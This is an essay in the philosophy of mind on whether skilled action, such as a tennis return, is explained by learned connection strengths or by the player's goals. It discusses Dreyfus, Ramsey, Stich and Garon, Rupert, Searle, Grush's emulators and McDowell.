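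The argument that learning needs some constraint is strong, since any finite set of examples can be generalised in many ways. The argument that it needs a human body is weaker. Dreyfus notes that a trainer can determine the order of a network's examples and that a researcher can define what counts as success. People who make these choices may pass on some of their own sense of what is similar, even to a network without a body. Experiments on trained networks are needed to find out how much they pass on.

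Dreyfus also allows that a disembodied being could master chess by playing on an imagined board, because it would need only to perceive or imagine positions and to change them. The rules of chess fix what counts as winning, whatever body the player has. His argument is therefore strongest for skills such as driving or returning a serve, in which the relevant similarities depend on what a body can reach, how it balances and what it feels like to get something wrong. Even there, the body contributes by shaping what someone learns from practice, and Dreyfus models how the learner retains this as a change in connection strengths.

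## The view that learned connection strengths explain skill completely

Dreyfus used neural networks to show how practice could shape a player's responses without giving her stored rules, but he still explained her stroke by what she felt and could do. A mechanist could accept the networks and reject that part of the explanation. On this view, the connection strengths in her brain and the signals from her eyes determine every movement of the racket. Anyone who knew all of them could explain the shot completely, and learning that she wanted to pass her opponent would add nothing to the explanation.

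Philosophers who explain actions by reasons also accept that neurons cause the stroke, so that fact does not establish that learned connection strengths explain skill completely. The mechanist also has to show that the player's desire to pass her opponent does not exist, or at least that it is just one more mechanism. Philosophers have argued for both claims about the mind in general, and their arguments also apply to skill.

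### A network that stores everything in the same weights

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that if networks of a certain kind are the right models of human memory, then there are no beliefs. They leave open whether these networks are the right models. Their examples concern beliefs, but they say the argument extends easily to other states of the same family, such as desires. The argument would therefore also apply to the player's intention to hit the ball down the line.

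Ramsey and colleagues begin with the everyday view of beliefs. Each belief has a content, and a person can gain or lose one belief without gaining or losing others. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs and desires also have their own effects. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she could do either at the office. If she goes there, we assume there is a fact about which desire made her go, even though either would have been enough. Similarly, a tennis player might know both that her opponent has left the line open and that he volleys badly on that side. Her coach can sensibly ask which of these beliefs made her hit down the line. Ramsey and colleagues call this set of assumptions propositional modularity.

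They then argue that a network can store information without storing it in separate states. To illustrate this, they trained a network to classify sentences about animals as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each sentence as 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so that "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. The training set contained ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Dogs have fins". Back-propagation adjusted the connection strengths until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified two sentences outside the training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

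If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, a network of this size has 68 connections (16 × 4 + 4). No group of them stores just one sentence. For example, the codes for dogs, cats and fish all begin with two 1s, so the eight connections from the first two input units contribute to the output for every sentence. Changing one of them to correct the answer about dogs' fur would also shift the answers about fish.

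Next, they trained a second network on the same 16 sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In one traditional kind of memory model, each proposition has its own labelled node, so adding a sentence means adding a node. The two networks, however, differed in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the sentence about eggs. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about eggs played a part in a particular output. If human memory works like this, neither the question about Alice nor the coach's question has an answer.

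The conclusion that beliefs do not exist needs one more step, since a theory can be wrong about things that are real. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but the astronomers who corrected him did not conclude that planets did not exist. Chemists did reject phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released, because nothing in the new chemistry was enough like it. Ramsey and colleagues think that beliefs would be rejected in the same way, because nothing in the network both has a content and acts separately from the rest. They admit that no exact test distinguishes cases like phlogiston from cases like the planets, and that their conclusion is a judgement call.

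Their argument works only if the network is a rival to everyday psychology, not a description of how the brain implements it. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but the sentence is still a separate item that the user can delete. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a trained network might contain a similarly hidden code, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it is there. But a mechanist who wants to draw conclusions about actual tennis players needs to show that no such code exists, and can't do so just by showing that practice changes connection strengths.

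Some critics proposed that beliefs are patterns of activity in the hidden units. "Dogs have fur" produced the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 in the four hidden units, and each of the other sentences produced its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that activity lasts only a moment, whereas most of us have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it. This answer works well for beliefs but poorly for the intention behind a tennis stroke, which need last no longer than the stroke. Even if the player's connections store everything together, part of the activity they produce might represent the target of her shot while she plays it. Researchers have since decoded plans from the activity of game-playing networks.

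Another difficulty is that people take in new information quickly. A player who hears between points that her opponent has hurt his wrist can start attacking that side at once, whereas the small network needs retraining to learn a single new sentence. Ramsey and colleagues discuss a similar objection about Henry's keys and reply that their conditional claim stands even if such networks cannot model human memory. That is correct, but it doesn't help the mechanist, who needs the networks to be good models.

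Other philosophers deny that the network shows that beliefs don't exist. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that quantum physics does not vindicate our everyday view of middle-sized objects, yet there are still tables and chairs. Saidel, in *What Price Neurophilosophy?*, observes that classical genetics does not reduce to molecular genetics, and that this is no reason to eliminate it. Ramsey and colleagues could reply that their model conflicts with common sense rather than merely failing to support it. On the common-sense view, a particular desire took Alice to the office, and their model leaves no room for that. How much the conflict matters depends on whether a belief has to be separable from other beliefs. Someone who thinks that having a belief is mostly a matter of what one is disposed to say and do could accept that beliefs are not separable and still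 hold that they exist.

### Rupert's case against a personal level

In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, Rupert allows that the best models of behaviour may well include beliefs, desires and conscious states. But he denies that these states belong to a separate level that philosophers can study by reflection and common sense, without neuroscience. In his view, philosophers too often dismiss inconvenient findings as merely subpersonal.

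His main evidence is how psychologists build models. He describes experiments in which Marco Perugini (2005) measured people's attitudes to snacks and smoking. Questionnaires recorded the attitudes people avowed, and other measures, including the Implicit Association Test, probed implicit attitudes, which they might not avow. For snacks, avowed attitudes predicted deliberate behaviour, while implicit ones predicted spontaneous behaviour. For smoking, how much a person's implicit attitude affected whether she smoked depended on her avowed attitude. Many philosophers would call the avowed attitudes personal and the implicit ones subpersonal, but Perugini put both into the same equations without assigning them to levels.

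A similar "mixed model" of the return of serve might include the player's belief that her opponent likes to serve wide, the delay in her visual system and how tired her legs are. Each could change how much the others mattered. A long visual delay, for instance, would make her rely more on the belief.

Defenders of the personal level reply that such models explain movements but not actions. A driver may make the same arm movement to signal a turn or to wave to a friend. Rupert answers that the causes differ. The causes of signalling include representations of the traffic and the rules of the road, and a goal state of getting other drivers to expect the turn. The causes of waving include a representation of the friend and a different goal state, and a twitch has neither set of causes. In the same way, Rupert could distinguish a passing shot from a ball that flies off the racket frame into the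 same corner.

Rupert's answer therefore relies on goal states, which he regards as subpersonal. If he is right, there is no separate personal level, but the player's goal still helps explain her shot. His view cannot simply be combined with that of Ramsey and colleagues, because he explains actions by the kind of state that their argument would eliminate.

Rupert's argument is strongest against autonomists who also want neuroscience to make personal capacities intelligible. The more closely brain processes match the structure of a personal capacity, such as reasoning, the better they explain it, but the harder it is to insist that discoveries about the brain could never change our view of that capacity. The evidence from modelling is weaker, because Perugini's equations show which measurements predict which behaviour, and they would be the same whether or not there were levels. Rupert also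 grants that there may be coherent ways to draw the distinction. Someone who uses Dänzer's thin definition can sort the terms of a mixed model into personal and subpersonal without claiming that either group is independent of the other.

### The chess program and its queen

Dennett gave an example in which a description in terms of beliefs is useful although nothing inside the system matches it. The designer of a chess program criticised a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped predict the program's play, since an opponent could usually count on chasing its queen around the board, but none of the program's explicit representations had that content.

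In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asks what such a remark explains and shows that several mechanisms could underlie it. For example, the program might search for moves with the least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if none of these moves scores well. If its designers built the scoring method for later stages of the game, the method may reward aggressive moves, which are rare at the start, so the search would reach the queen too soon.

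Alternatively, the program might use poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents would tend to respond to these tactics in similar ways, until only a queen move could protect the program's knights. In that case, Cummins says, early queen deployment is really the opponent's goal.

Or the program might contain an instruction to move the queen if it is early in the game. Cummins denies that even this would be a belief. The program would execute the instruction without representing it, just as a rubber band stretches without representing a rule about stretching. He holds that a system believes a claim only if it represents the claim, can use it as a premise in reasoning, and can assess it against evidence.

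The designer's remark describes a pattern in the program's games that someone reading the code might miss, but it does not explain why the pattern occurs or when it would stop. If the program's poor tactics are to blame, the program may keep its queen back against a beginner who fails to exploit them. The right repair also depends on the mechanism. Giving less weight to aggression would fix the problem if the scoring method caused it, but would not affect a direct instruction to move the queen.

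This supports the mechanist's suspicion that talk of goals can be a convenient summary that matches nothing inside the system. By Dennett's own 1969 standard, the program also has no real reason for its queen moves, because no inner event with the matching content helps to cause them.

A skilled player's aim is more than a habit of this sort. A tennis player who learns that her favourite shot is losing her points can choose another, whereas in the cases Cummins describes, nobody could change the program's play by telling it that early queen moves lose games.

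### The argument from proportionality

Suppose two tennis players learned the game from different coaches, and their connection strengths differ throughout. Each notices that her opponent has a weak backhand and aims at it. Someone then tells each of them to lose the next point on purpose, and both hit the ball wide. With the second player's connection strengths but the same aim, the first player would still have hit to the backhand. With her own connection strengths and a different aim, she hits somewhere else. The difference in where the ball goes is therefore due to the aim, not to the particular connection strengths.

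The argument relies on the philosopher Stephen Yablo's principle of proportionality, which holds that a good causal explanation cites a cause specific enough to make the difference, but no more specific. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. The right explanation is that the card was red. "Because the card was scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one, and "because it was coloured" is too general, since it would have ignored a green one. Similarly, a list of one player's connection strengths is too specific to explain her shot, since she would have played the same shot with slightly different strengths. "She was aiming at his backhand" is specific enough without including that extra detail.

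Ramsey and colleagues note that indefinitely many networks could store the information that dogs have fur without sharing any feature describable in terms of units and weights. They infer that people who believe that dogs have fur do not form a genuine psychological kind. The argument from proportionality has the same main premise, but its conclusion is that a description in terms of units and weights misses what these systems have in common. The behaviour of the two players supports this second conclusion. If people who aim at a backhand respond in similar ways to an instruction to lose, a change of opponent or news of an injury, then knowing their aim lets us predict what they will do, which is how Ramsey and colleagues expect a genuine kind to work.

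A mechanist will rightly point out that something must have changed in each player's brain when she heard the instruction. But this was mostly a change in the activity of her neurons, and hardly at all in the connection strengths that years of practice had built up. The same connection strengths can produce both a good shot and a deliberate miss, so they cannot explain by themselves why she played one and not the other. The mechanist can add the activity to the explanation, but it will also differ in detail between the two players, so the argument applies to it as well.

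The mechanist's better reply is that all this shows only that a coarser description is useful. Rupert notes that being a table is a more abstract property than being an end table, but a sitting room does not therefore contain two levels of reality or call for two styles of explanation. "Aiming at the backhand" might likewise be a rough description of something that a detailed model describes better. Rupert imagines one model containing only beliefs and desires and a second that adds subpersonal factors. The second predicts better in most situations, although the simpler one is good enough for some purposes.

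This reply succeeds against anyone who infers a separate personal level from proportionality alone. It does not show that connection strengths explain everything, because the coarser description specifies what the two players had in common and a list of weights does not. The mechanist also has to explain why the different brain states all count as instances of the same thing. Perhaps they share some computational feature that directs the ball to the backhand, in which case the mechanism may contain a goal state of the kind Rupert accepts. Or perhaps they share only the fact that each belongs to a player who is aiming there, in which case the mechanist is using the personal-level description to group the mechanisms.

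Even so, the argument does not prove that either player represents her goal. Dreyfus could say that the instruction to lose changed which shots the situation prompted each of them to play. The aim is also not always the proportional cause. If both players aim at the same spot and one misses by a foot, the explanation may well be the details of her connection strengths.

### Subpersonal facts as parts of what a person does

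Both sides have so far treated the player's aim and her mechanisms as competing explanations of her skill. Colombo (2012), in *Constitutive relevance and the personal/subpersonal distinction*, argues that some subpersonal facts are partly constitutive of personal-level phenomena. A fact is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if it concerns part of what the phenomenon consists in, and merely enabling if it only makes the phenomenon possible. For example, the oxygen in the player's blood enables her to read a serve, but the circuits that practice has tuned to the ball's spin and flight may be part of her reading it.

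Colombo argues against McDowell and Hornsby. Hornsby holds that mental causation is visible only at the personal level, and both hold that knowledge of mechanisms cannot show what a person's behaviour consists in. Colombo replies that it sometimes can, and he applies his view to addiction.

Applying it to skill requires a way to tell parts from background conditions. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, define the constitutively relevant things as the parts of the mechanism responsible for a phenomenon. Under the test they revisit, mutual manipulability, changing a part should change the phenomenon, and changing the phenomenon should change the part. For example, disturbing the player's visual circuits would make her misread serves, and having her read serves would make those circuits more active. But a crude version of the test would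 also count her heart as a part, since stopping it would end the rally and a long rally makes it beat faster. A more convincing experiment would alter a circuit slightly and produce a specific error, such as misjudging only serves with heavy slice.

If Colombo's claim holds for skill, it weakens the autonomists' position, because a personal-level account of how a player reads a serve could then be wrong about what that involves, and neuroscientists could correct it. But the claim doesn't support doing without the personal level, because if certain circuits partly constitute the player's reading of the serve, then the player does read the serve. Colombo also claims only that *some* subpersonal facts are relevant in this way to *some* personal-level phenomena, so each skill needs its own evidence.

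### A complete causal story and a complete explanation

A complete causal account of the return would list every physical event from the server's stroke to hers, with the causes of each. It need not mention what she wanted. A complete explanation also has to show which of those events and conditions mattered to the result, and what would have happened if they had been different.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025) quote Craver's requirement that a good mechanistic explanation describe "all and only" the relevant components. A full list of the player's connection strengths includes all the relevant ones, but also irrelevant ones, such as those that help her recognise her aunt's voice. To leave these out, a scientist first has to decide what needs explaining. The set of relevant connections may be much larger for her ability to pass an opponent with any of several strokes than for where the ball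 landed.

Rupert would say that scientists need to explain only behavioural data, such as reaction times and errors, and need not assume any personal-level capacities. But a player may hit one ball wide by mistake and another to exactly the same spot on purpose, because she has agreed to lose. A theory that treated the two shots as the same result would fail to predict what she does on the next point. Rupert can distinguish the shots by their different goal states, but then the explanation again includes more than connection strengths. De Pinedo and Noble go further and hold that a complete account of any agent needs both personal-level and subpersonal explanation.

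Everyone in this debate can accept that the causal story is complete. Among the arguments for mechanism, only Ramsey and colleagues' would remove the player's goal from the explanation, and it depends on a condition that nobody has shown to hold for human skill. Rupert's argument, if it succeeds, removes the separate personal level but keeps the goal. The proportionality argument shows that individual weights do not fully explain skill, but the missing part could be a fact about the whole player or a coarser fact about her brain. To choose between these, we need to know whether, contrary to Dreyfus's view, anything in a skilled player represents the goal she is pursuing.

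## Critics who hold that skilled action represents its goals

Many of Dreyfus's critics think that something in a fluent player represents what she is trying to do, but they locate it differently. John Searle, Dreyfus's colleague at Berkeley, argues from what it is for any action to succeed. Others argue from how a brain could control a moving arm.

### Searle on success and failure

Searle (2005), in *The Phenomenological Illusion*, uses the term "conditions of satisfaction" for the conditions under which a belief is true or an intention is carried out. He counts any mental state that has such conditions as a representation. On this view, the tennis player's intention represents the ball's passing her opponent, because that has to happen for her to succeed. Her intention must also cause her movement. If someone had jolted her arm and sent the ball to the same spot, she would not have done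 what she intended.

Searle distinguishes a prior intention, which a person forms before acting, from an intention in action, which she has while acting. He does not think that a separate thought has to precede each stroke. As McDowell (2011) explains, a person may never act on a prior intention, because she forgets it or changes her mind, and she can act intentionally on the spur of the moment without one. Dreyfus had said that people in a lift who shuffle to a comfortable distance from one another have no intention of doing so. Searle replies that they do it intentionally, perhaps without noticing, and that their shuffling is nothing like the contractions of the gut.

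Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, explain how Searle and Dreyfus differ about causation. Searle holds that fit and causation run in opposite directions in perception and action. When the player sees the server coming forward, her experience has to fit the world, and the world causes it. When she hits the ball past him, the world has to fit her intention, and her intention causes the change. Dreyfus accepts Searle's account of fit, but he holds that an absorbed player feels the situation, not her intention, causing the stroke.

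In his 1983 book *Intentionality*, Searle also claimed that acting has a characteristic experience, and that a conscious person always knows without observation what she is doing. Dreyfus often answered by citing the basketball player Larry Bird, who said that he often passed the ball and realised it only a moment later. Searle's evidence came from two cases. In one, an electrode moves a man's arm without his feeling that he is moving it. In the other, someone holds down a man's anaesthetised arm, and he may feel, with his eyes shut, that he is moving it. Gehrman and Schwenkler reply on Dreyfus's behalf that neither case resembles ordinary purposeful activity. The cases still show that the sense of acting and the movement can occur separately, but not that a fluent player feels her intention causing anything. Bird's remark suggests that she may not.

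### Whether Dreyfus confuses logic with experience

In his 2005 paper, Searle argues his case without relying on what acting feels like. He accuses Dreyfus of a "phenomenological illusion", the assumption that whatever is missing from experience is missing from the mind. He points out that skiers may feel that their skis are part of their bodies even though skis have no nerve endings.

Searle prefers to ask what we would say about possible cases, and he borrows an example from Paul Grice. A woman is looking at a vase when someone slips a mirror in front of her that reflects an identical vase. Her experience does not change, but she no longer sees the first vase, because it no longer causes her experience. Seeing an object therefore requires that the object cause the experience, though people do not usually notice this condition. Searle thinks that intentions have a similar condition. Walking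 to the door while concentrating on it feels different from walking there absent-mindedly, but in both cases he succeeds only if his intention causes his movements.

Dreyfus had suggested that a tennis stroke has "conditions of improvement" instead of conditions of satisfaction, since a player can sense that her swing is getting better without having a goal for it to match. Searle answers that anyone who tries to improve can succeed or fail, so conditions of improvement are one kind of condition of satisfaction. A player can fail to make a better swing without knowing in advance how a perfect one would feel.

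In *Intelligence without representation*, however, Dreyfus distinguishes a logical requirement on action from a phenomenological one. The logical requirement is that an action have conditions of satisfaction. The phenomenological requirement is that the agent have these conditions in mind as a goal, or at least be able to entertain that goal consciously. Dreyfus accepts a minimal version of the first, rejects the second, and accuses Searle of conflating them. Searle's 1983 claims about the experience of acting lend the accusation some support.

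Searle's argument establishes less than it seems to once the two requirements are separated. He says that his notion of representation applies "trivially" to anything in this domain that has conditions of satisfaction. If so, saying that the player represents her goal means only that she can succeed or fail, which Dreyfus accepted. It does not follow that some inner state stands for the ball's going down the line and guides her arm because it stands for that. Searle also makes the stronger claim that her intention is realised in her brain and causes her movement. But we cannot tell from an analysis of what counts as success which brain state does this, or whether any single state does.

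### Goals the player cannot put into words

Webber thinks a player can represent her goal without using concepts. Such a representation specifies a possible state of affairs but plays no part in reasoning. The player cannot infer it from her beliefs, infer other beliefs from it, or state it when someone asks.

This idea lets him answer several of Dreyfus's arguments. Dreyfus observed that a stroke can feel right even when bad luck keeps the ball from going over the net, and awkward even when the ball goes over. Webber replies that the player's brain may represent both the movement and its result, and that she can achieve either without the other. Dreyfus also objected that an intention to return the ball is either satisfied or not, whereas a movement can feel more or less appropriate. Webber sees no reason why a representation could not specify an ideal movement that actual movements approach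 more or less closely.

Dreyfus's other evidence concerned Schneider, a brain-damaged former soldier whom Merleau-Ponty discusses. Schneider could grasp his nose when asked to, but could not point to it. Dreyfus reasoned that if a representation of the nose's location had guided Schneider's grasp, Schneider could also have used it to point. Webber answers that this is true only of conceptual representations, whose parts are available for other thoughts. Schneider may have had a representation that he could use only for grasping.

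These replies show that Dreyfus's evidence is compatible with represented goals, but not that skilled action involves them. Webber's proposal also raises a difficulty. A player who agrees to lose the next point will hit the ball somewhere else, so the representation of her target must respond to that agreement. If the representation has no inferential connection with her beliefs, it must be connected to them in some other way. Philosophers who divide skill between intentions and motor processes try to provide such a connection.

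### Representational parts and emulators

*Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* published several commentaries alongside Dreyfus's paper in 2002. In one of them, *Representational parts*, Rick Grush and Pete Mandik argue that the skilled performances he describes do involve representations. They consider the objection that they have found only a global state of the whole organism. Such a state would explain little because it is not projectible, which means that observing it in some cases gives no grounds for predicting new ones. The total state of a player's brain and body during one return, for example, will never recur. Grush and Mandik answer that the representations they have in mind are parts of persons, and that these parts do explain behaviour. If one circuit tracks the racket in both forehands and backhands, a scientist who knows how disturbing that circuit affects a player's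 forehand can predict how it will affect her backhand.

In *An introduction to the main principles of emulation*, Grush (2002) describes a part that could do this. He proposes that the brain builds models, called emulators, of things it interacts with, such as the body. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends the emulator a copy of the command, called an efference copy. The emulator runs in parallel with the body and predicts the sensory feedback.

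The brain can then combine the prediction with the actual report. Grush takes his method for this from engineering, where it is known as a Kalman filter. In a simple case with a single quantity to estimate, the rule is

estimate = prediction + K × (report − prediction)

K = V_p / (V_p + V_r)

V_p and V_r are the variances of the prediction and the report, which measure how widely each scatters around the true value. Suppose the emulator predicts that the racket is 40 cm from the ball, and the senses report 44 cm. If V_p is 1 and V_r is 3, then K is 1/4 and the estimate is 41 cm. In poor light, V_r would be larger, so K would be smaller and the estimate would be closer to the prediction.

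An emulator is a much better candidate for a representation than anything in the four-unit network. Its prediction stands for the position of the racket, and other processes use it for that reason. The prediction can also be wrong, and the difference between prediction and report then helps to correct the estimate. The brain can even run the emulator off-line, which is how *The emulation theory of representation* (2004) explains motor imagery. When a player in the changing room imagines a backhand, her brain sends commands to the emulator of her arm while the arm stays still. She has no ball to respond to, so it is hard to describe what the emulator is doing without saying that it stands in for the arm.

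But an emulator represents what a movement will lead to, which need not be what the player wants. To choose a stroke, her motor system might predict the result of each option and compare it with a target, such as the ball landing near the sideline, in which case it would represent her goal. Or it might have learned to score the predicted situations as better or worse, much as Dreyfus's player senses that she is getting warmer, and choose the stroke with the best score. It would then represent several possible futures without representing any of them in advance as the goal. If motor systems work in this second way, Dreyfus is wrong that skilled action needs no representations in the brain, but much of what he says about goals could still be true. Only experiments can show whether players' brains work in either way.

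### Dreyfus's reply and the senses of "representation"

Another commentator welcomed Dreyfus's paper as a break with two assumptions that had misled philosophers of mind. One was that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is at risk unless science vindicates it, and the other was that science could vindicate it only by finding the contents of those beliefs and desires represented in the brain. Someone who rejects both can say that the player wanted to pass her opponent even if neuroscientists have not found that goal represented in her brain.

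Dreyfus (2002) asks in the subtitle of *Refocusing the question*, his reply to the commentators, whether there can be skilful coping without "propositional representations or brain representations". His original paper had said that skilled action needs neither, and his critics dispute different parts of this claim. Searle insists that intentions have propositional content, but does not identify any part of the brain that carries it. Other critics appeal to emulators, which are parts of the brain whose content need not be propositional.

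Dreyfus later made a limited concession. According to Cappuccio and Wheeler, in *Ground-Level Intelligence*, he agreed in 2008 that people use representations to cope when something disturbs their activity, as when equipment breaks. He still held that all such coping depends on a more basic familiarity with the world that involves no representations. The concession goes little further than his 2002 paper, in which deliberate, willed movements take over when fluent coping breaks down.

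The disagreement is partly about how little a state can do and still count as a representation. In *Representation and deliberate action*, Shaun Gallagher describes two extremes. The first is a conscious image between the perceiver and the world, an idea that Merleau-Ponty and Dreyfus both reject. The second is a pattern of neural firing, or the wiring itself, such as the maps of the body in the brain's sensory and motor areas. Gallagher asks in what sense a pattern of neurons could refer to anything, and how its workings could become something the person experiences.

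Andy Clark, who also commented on Dreyfus's paper in *Skills, spills and the nature of mindful action* (2002), is one of several philosophers whose work suggests that action may require only a minimal form of representation. In *Are minimal representations still representations?* (2008), Gallagher objects that none of their notions of minimal representation applies to action itself. He prefers to explain action by self-organising processes that continuously affect one another. Wheeler, one of the philosophers he criticises, replies that representing may be the brain's distinctive contribution to cognition even if other contributions are not representational. The two approaches seem compatible, since an emulator can be in constant two-way interaction with the arm and still represent the arm's position.

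### Changing the situation

Cappuccio and Wheeler think that Dreyfus's account also fails to explain how skilled people change the situation they are in. Their main example is King George VI, who furiously repeated tongue twisters to control his stutter just before he announced on the radio that Britain was at war. In their view, both his personal history and the studio discouraged him from speaking. Dreyfus can explain how people respond when their circumstances change by saying that things at the edge of their attention keep them ready to act. But the king had to bring about a more favourable situation himself. Cappuccio and Wheeler argue that his tongue twisters pointed to this possible situation, and so represented it.

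These critics have in mind "action-oriented representations", which are specific to an action, centred on the agent and tied to a context. A simple example comes from Toto, a robot Maja Mataric described in 1991. Toto wandered around an office using sonar and a compass. If it kept detecting something close on its right while its heading stayed the same, it recorded a "right wall". It linked such landmarks into a map and found its way by following sequences of them. The map recorded the robot's own history of sensing and moving rather than an objective floor plan.

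Toto's map is a convincing representation, but it was useful for only one task, so the robot never had to switch contexts as the king did. The king's tongue twisters are less convincing as representations, because they may have loosened his tongue and calmed his nerves without standing for anything. Cappuccio and Wheeler also allow that repeating them may have been the only response open to him in his situation, which is close to what Dreyfus would say.

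They take a better example from John Sutton's work on cricket. In one-day matches before the 2005 Ashes series, the England batsman Andrew Strauss more than once planned to move far across to one side and use the bowler's pace to lift the ball over a fielder behind him. In circumstances that called for less daring, such a delivery would not have prompted that shot. Dreyfus could reply that the plan changed which shot the next ball would prompt, and that Strauss then simply responded to the ball. On this account, Strauss would not represent a goal during the stroke, but he would still have played the stroke because of a goal he had represented shortly before.

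### Whose goal it is

Even if neuroscientists found a state in the player's motor system that represented the ball landing near the sideline, and that guided her arm because it represented this, it would not follow that landing the ball there was *her* goal. When she looks up towards the sun to serve, circuits in her brain narrow her pupils. One might describe these circuits as representing the brightness of the light and aiming to keep it within a certain range, but she has no such aim and may not know that her pupils have changed. Grush and Mandik may be right that representations are parts of persons, but a part of a person can represent a goal that the person does not have.

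A person might also have a goal that no part of her brain represents. Gallagher's *Intentions and Representations* (2024) discusses the philosopher Kathy Wilkes, who was unsure whether subpersonal representations are real. She still thought it useful to explain people's actions by their intentions, even if such explanations might not be scientific.

The player can change her target for a reason, unlike the width of her pupils. If she hears that her opponent has hurt his wrist, for example, she can aim at his weak side instead. To show that a goal represented in her motor system is hers, Dreyfus's critics would have to show that it depends in this way on what she notices and believes.

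## McDowell's view of skill as the exercise of a subject's concepts

McDowell starts from the fact that the player can say what she was doing and why, rather than looking for her goal among the circuits that guide her arm. He holds that the abilities she would use to say this were already at work when she hit the ball. He calls them conceptual capacities, meaning capacities that a subject can also use in explicit thought and in giving reasons. In his view, neuroscientists can explain how she is able to see an opening and hit the ball into it, but not what her seeing it consists in or what it is for her to hit the ball there for a reason.

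### What the frog's eye tells the frog

McDowell's argument for separating these two tasks concerns perception. In *The Content of Perceptual Experience* (1994), reprinted in Noe and Thompson's *Vision and Mind* (2002), he discusses a 1959 paper by J. Y. Lettvin and colleagues, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. He defends its title against the suggestion, endorsed by Dennett, that it should end with "the Frog". "Telling" is a metaphor for signals that pass from one part of an animal to another, such as from the eye to whatever controls the legs and tongue. The frog is not a further part that receives these signals. If anything tells the frog about its surroundings, it is the surroundings themselves, which the frog sees with its eyes.

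Facts about the mechanism still matter to what we say about the frog. A frog's visual system reacts to any small moving speck, so McDowell thinks it more accurate to say that the frog sees a small moving thing in a certain place than that it sees a bug, as someone watching it feed may suppose. Here neuroscientists have corrected a claim about the whole animal. McDowell's separation of the two levels therefore avoids Rupert's complaint about philosophers ignoring inconvenient findings. McDowell insists only that the corrected claim is still about the frog and what it can find out about its surroundings.

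McDowell thinks that theories of inner processing can explain only what enables an animal to perceive, not what its perceiving consists in. He borrows Dennett's remark that the brain is a syntactic engine, not a semantic one, because its states affect one another through their physical structure, whatever they might mean. A brain would work the same way in a laboratory vat as in a skull. Scientists describe it *as if* it interpreted signals, and McDowell thinks they need to, since a frog could not catch anything without complex internal structure and nobody knows how else to describe that structure. But if seeing consisted in having inner states with only "as if" content, then it would only be as if the frog saw.

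That reasoning depends on the premise that inner states have no real content of their own. McDowell supports it by pointing out that a brain knows and understands nothing. Someone who believes in emulators can agree, but reply that a state can represent something even if the part of the brain that contains it understands nothing. On this view, an emulator's prediction of the racket's position has content because of its connection with the racket and its use by other processes. McDowell gives a good reason not to confuse the player with her brain, but it does not rule out that her seeing consists partly in representations in her brain.

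McDowell also objects to Dennett's account of conscious perception as access to some of the content circulating inside us. Dennett compared seeing the pages in front of him to a "presentiment", like the hunch that someone is looking over one's shoulder. McDowell replies that seeing, unlike even a well-founded hunch, puts the object itself in view. When the player sees the server, she can think that *he* is coming forward without inferring that someone must be causing her experience. Only her visual system works from patterns of light. J. J. Gibson denied that perceiving is processing information, and Marr thought Gibson had underestimated how hard the processing is. McDowell uses the same distinction to settle their dispute. He thinks Gibson was right that the animal doesn't process information when it perceives, although its visual system does the difficult processing Marr described.

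### Where Hornsby thinks explanation stops

Hornsby defends a similar separation for action. She thinks that anyone who adopts Dennett's early distinction must accept that explanations by what a person wants and believes are genuine, and that facts about the person's parts do not answer the same questions. She contrasts persons with gases. Physicists can also explain a gas's behaviour by describing its molecules, but she thinks no one could explain the player's choice of shot by describing neurons, because that would not show the player's reason for it.

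Hornsby supports this with an argument about Descartes, who thought that the soul moves a gland in the brain, which drives fluid through the nerves and so moves the hand. But the soul wills the hand to move. If it moves the hand directly, it has a magical power, like moving a distant object by thought. If it moves the hand indirectly, it must know how the gland affects the hand, since an agent can bring something about indirectly only by knowing how, and souls don't have this knowledge. Hornsby thinks the same difficulty faces anyone who replaces the soul with part of the brain.

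Hornsby's solution is to stop asking how the player does something once it is basic, meaning that she does not need to know how to do it by doing something else. The player passes the server by hitting the ball down the line, but if someone asks how she moves her hand, the answer is "She just can". What gives the player's nervous system this ability is a good question, but Hornsby leaves it to scientists.

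The argument works against people who treat a part of the brain as a small agent, though Hornsby acknowledges that few philosophers admit to doing this. An event in the brain can move a hand through a series of other events without knowing anything, just as a thermostat can turn on a boiler. A physicalist can say that the player's trying to hit the ball is an event of this kind. Hornsby can still say that nobody would recognise the event as a *trying* without considering the whole person, but that point is about explanation and does not show that the event isn't physical.

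Her position offers a reply to Ramsey and colleagues, who argued that if memory works like their small network, there are no beliefs. If explanations by beliefs do not require each belief to be a separate item inside the head, then finding no such items would not discredit them. Evidence can still count against personal-level explanations. Suppose the player says that she went down the line because she saw the server move, but recordings show that she had begun that stroke before he moved. Her explanation would be false. A better one might be that she expected him to move, which is also a personal-level explanation.

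### The myth of the mental

McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994) concerns how experience can justify beliefs. Sellars had attacked what he called the Myth of the Given, the idea that bare sensory input could justify a belief without concepts. McDowell concludes that experience must already involve concepts. If seeing the server come forward gives the player a reason to believe that he is coming forward, then what she sees must be something she could also judge to be so. McDowell treats action in the same way, and holds that a limb movement that didn't involve her concepts would merely happen to her.

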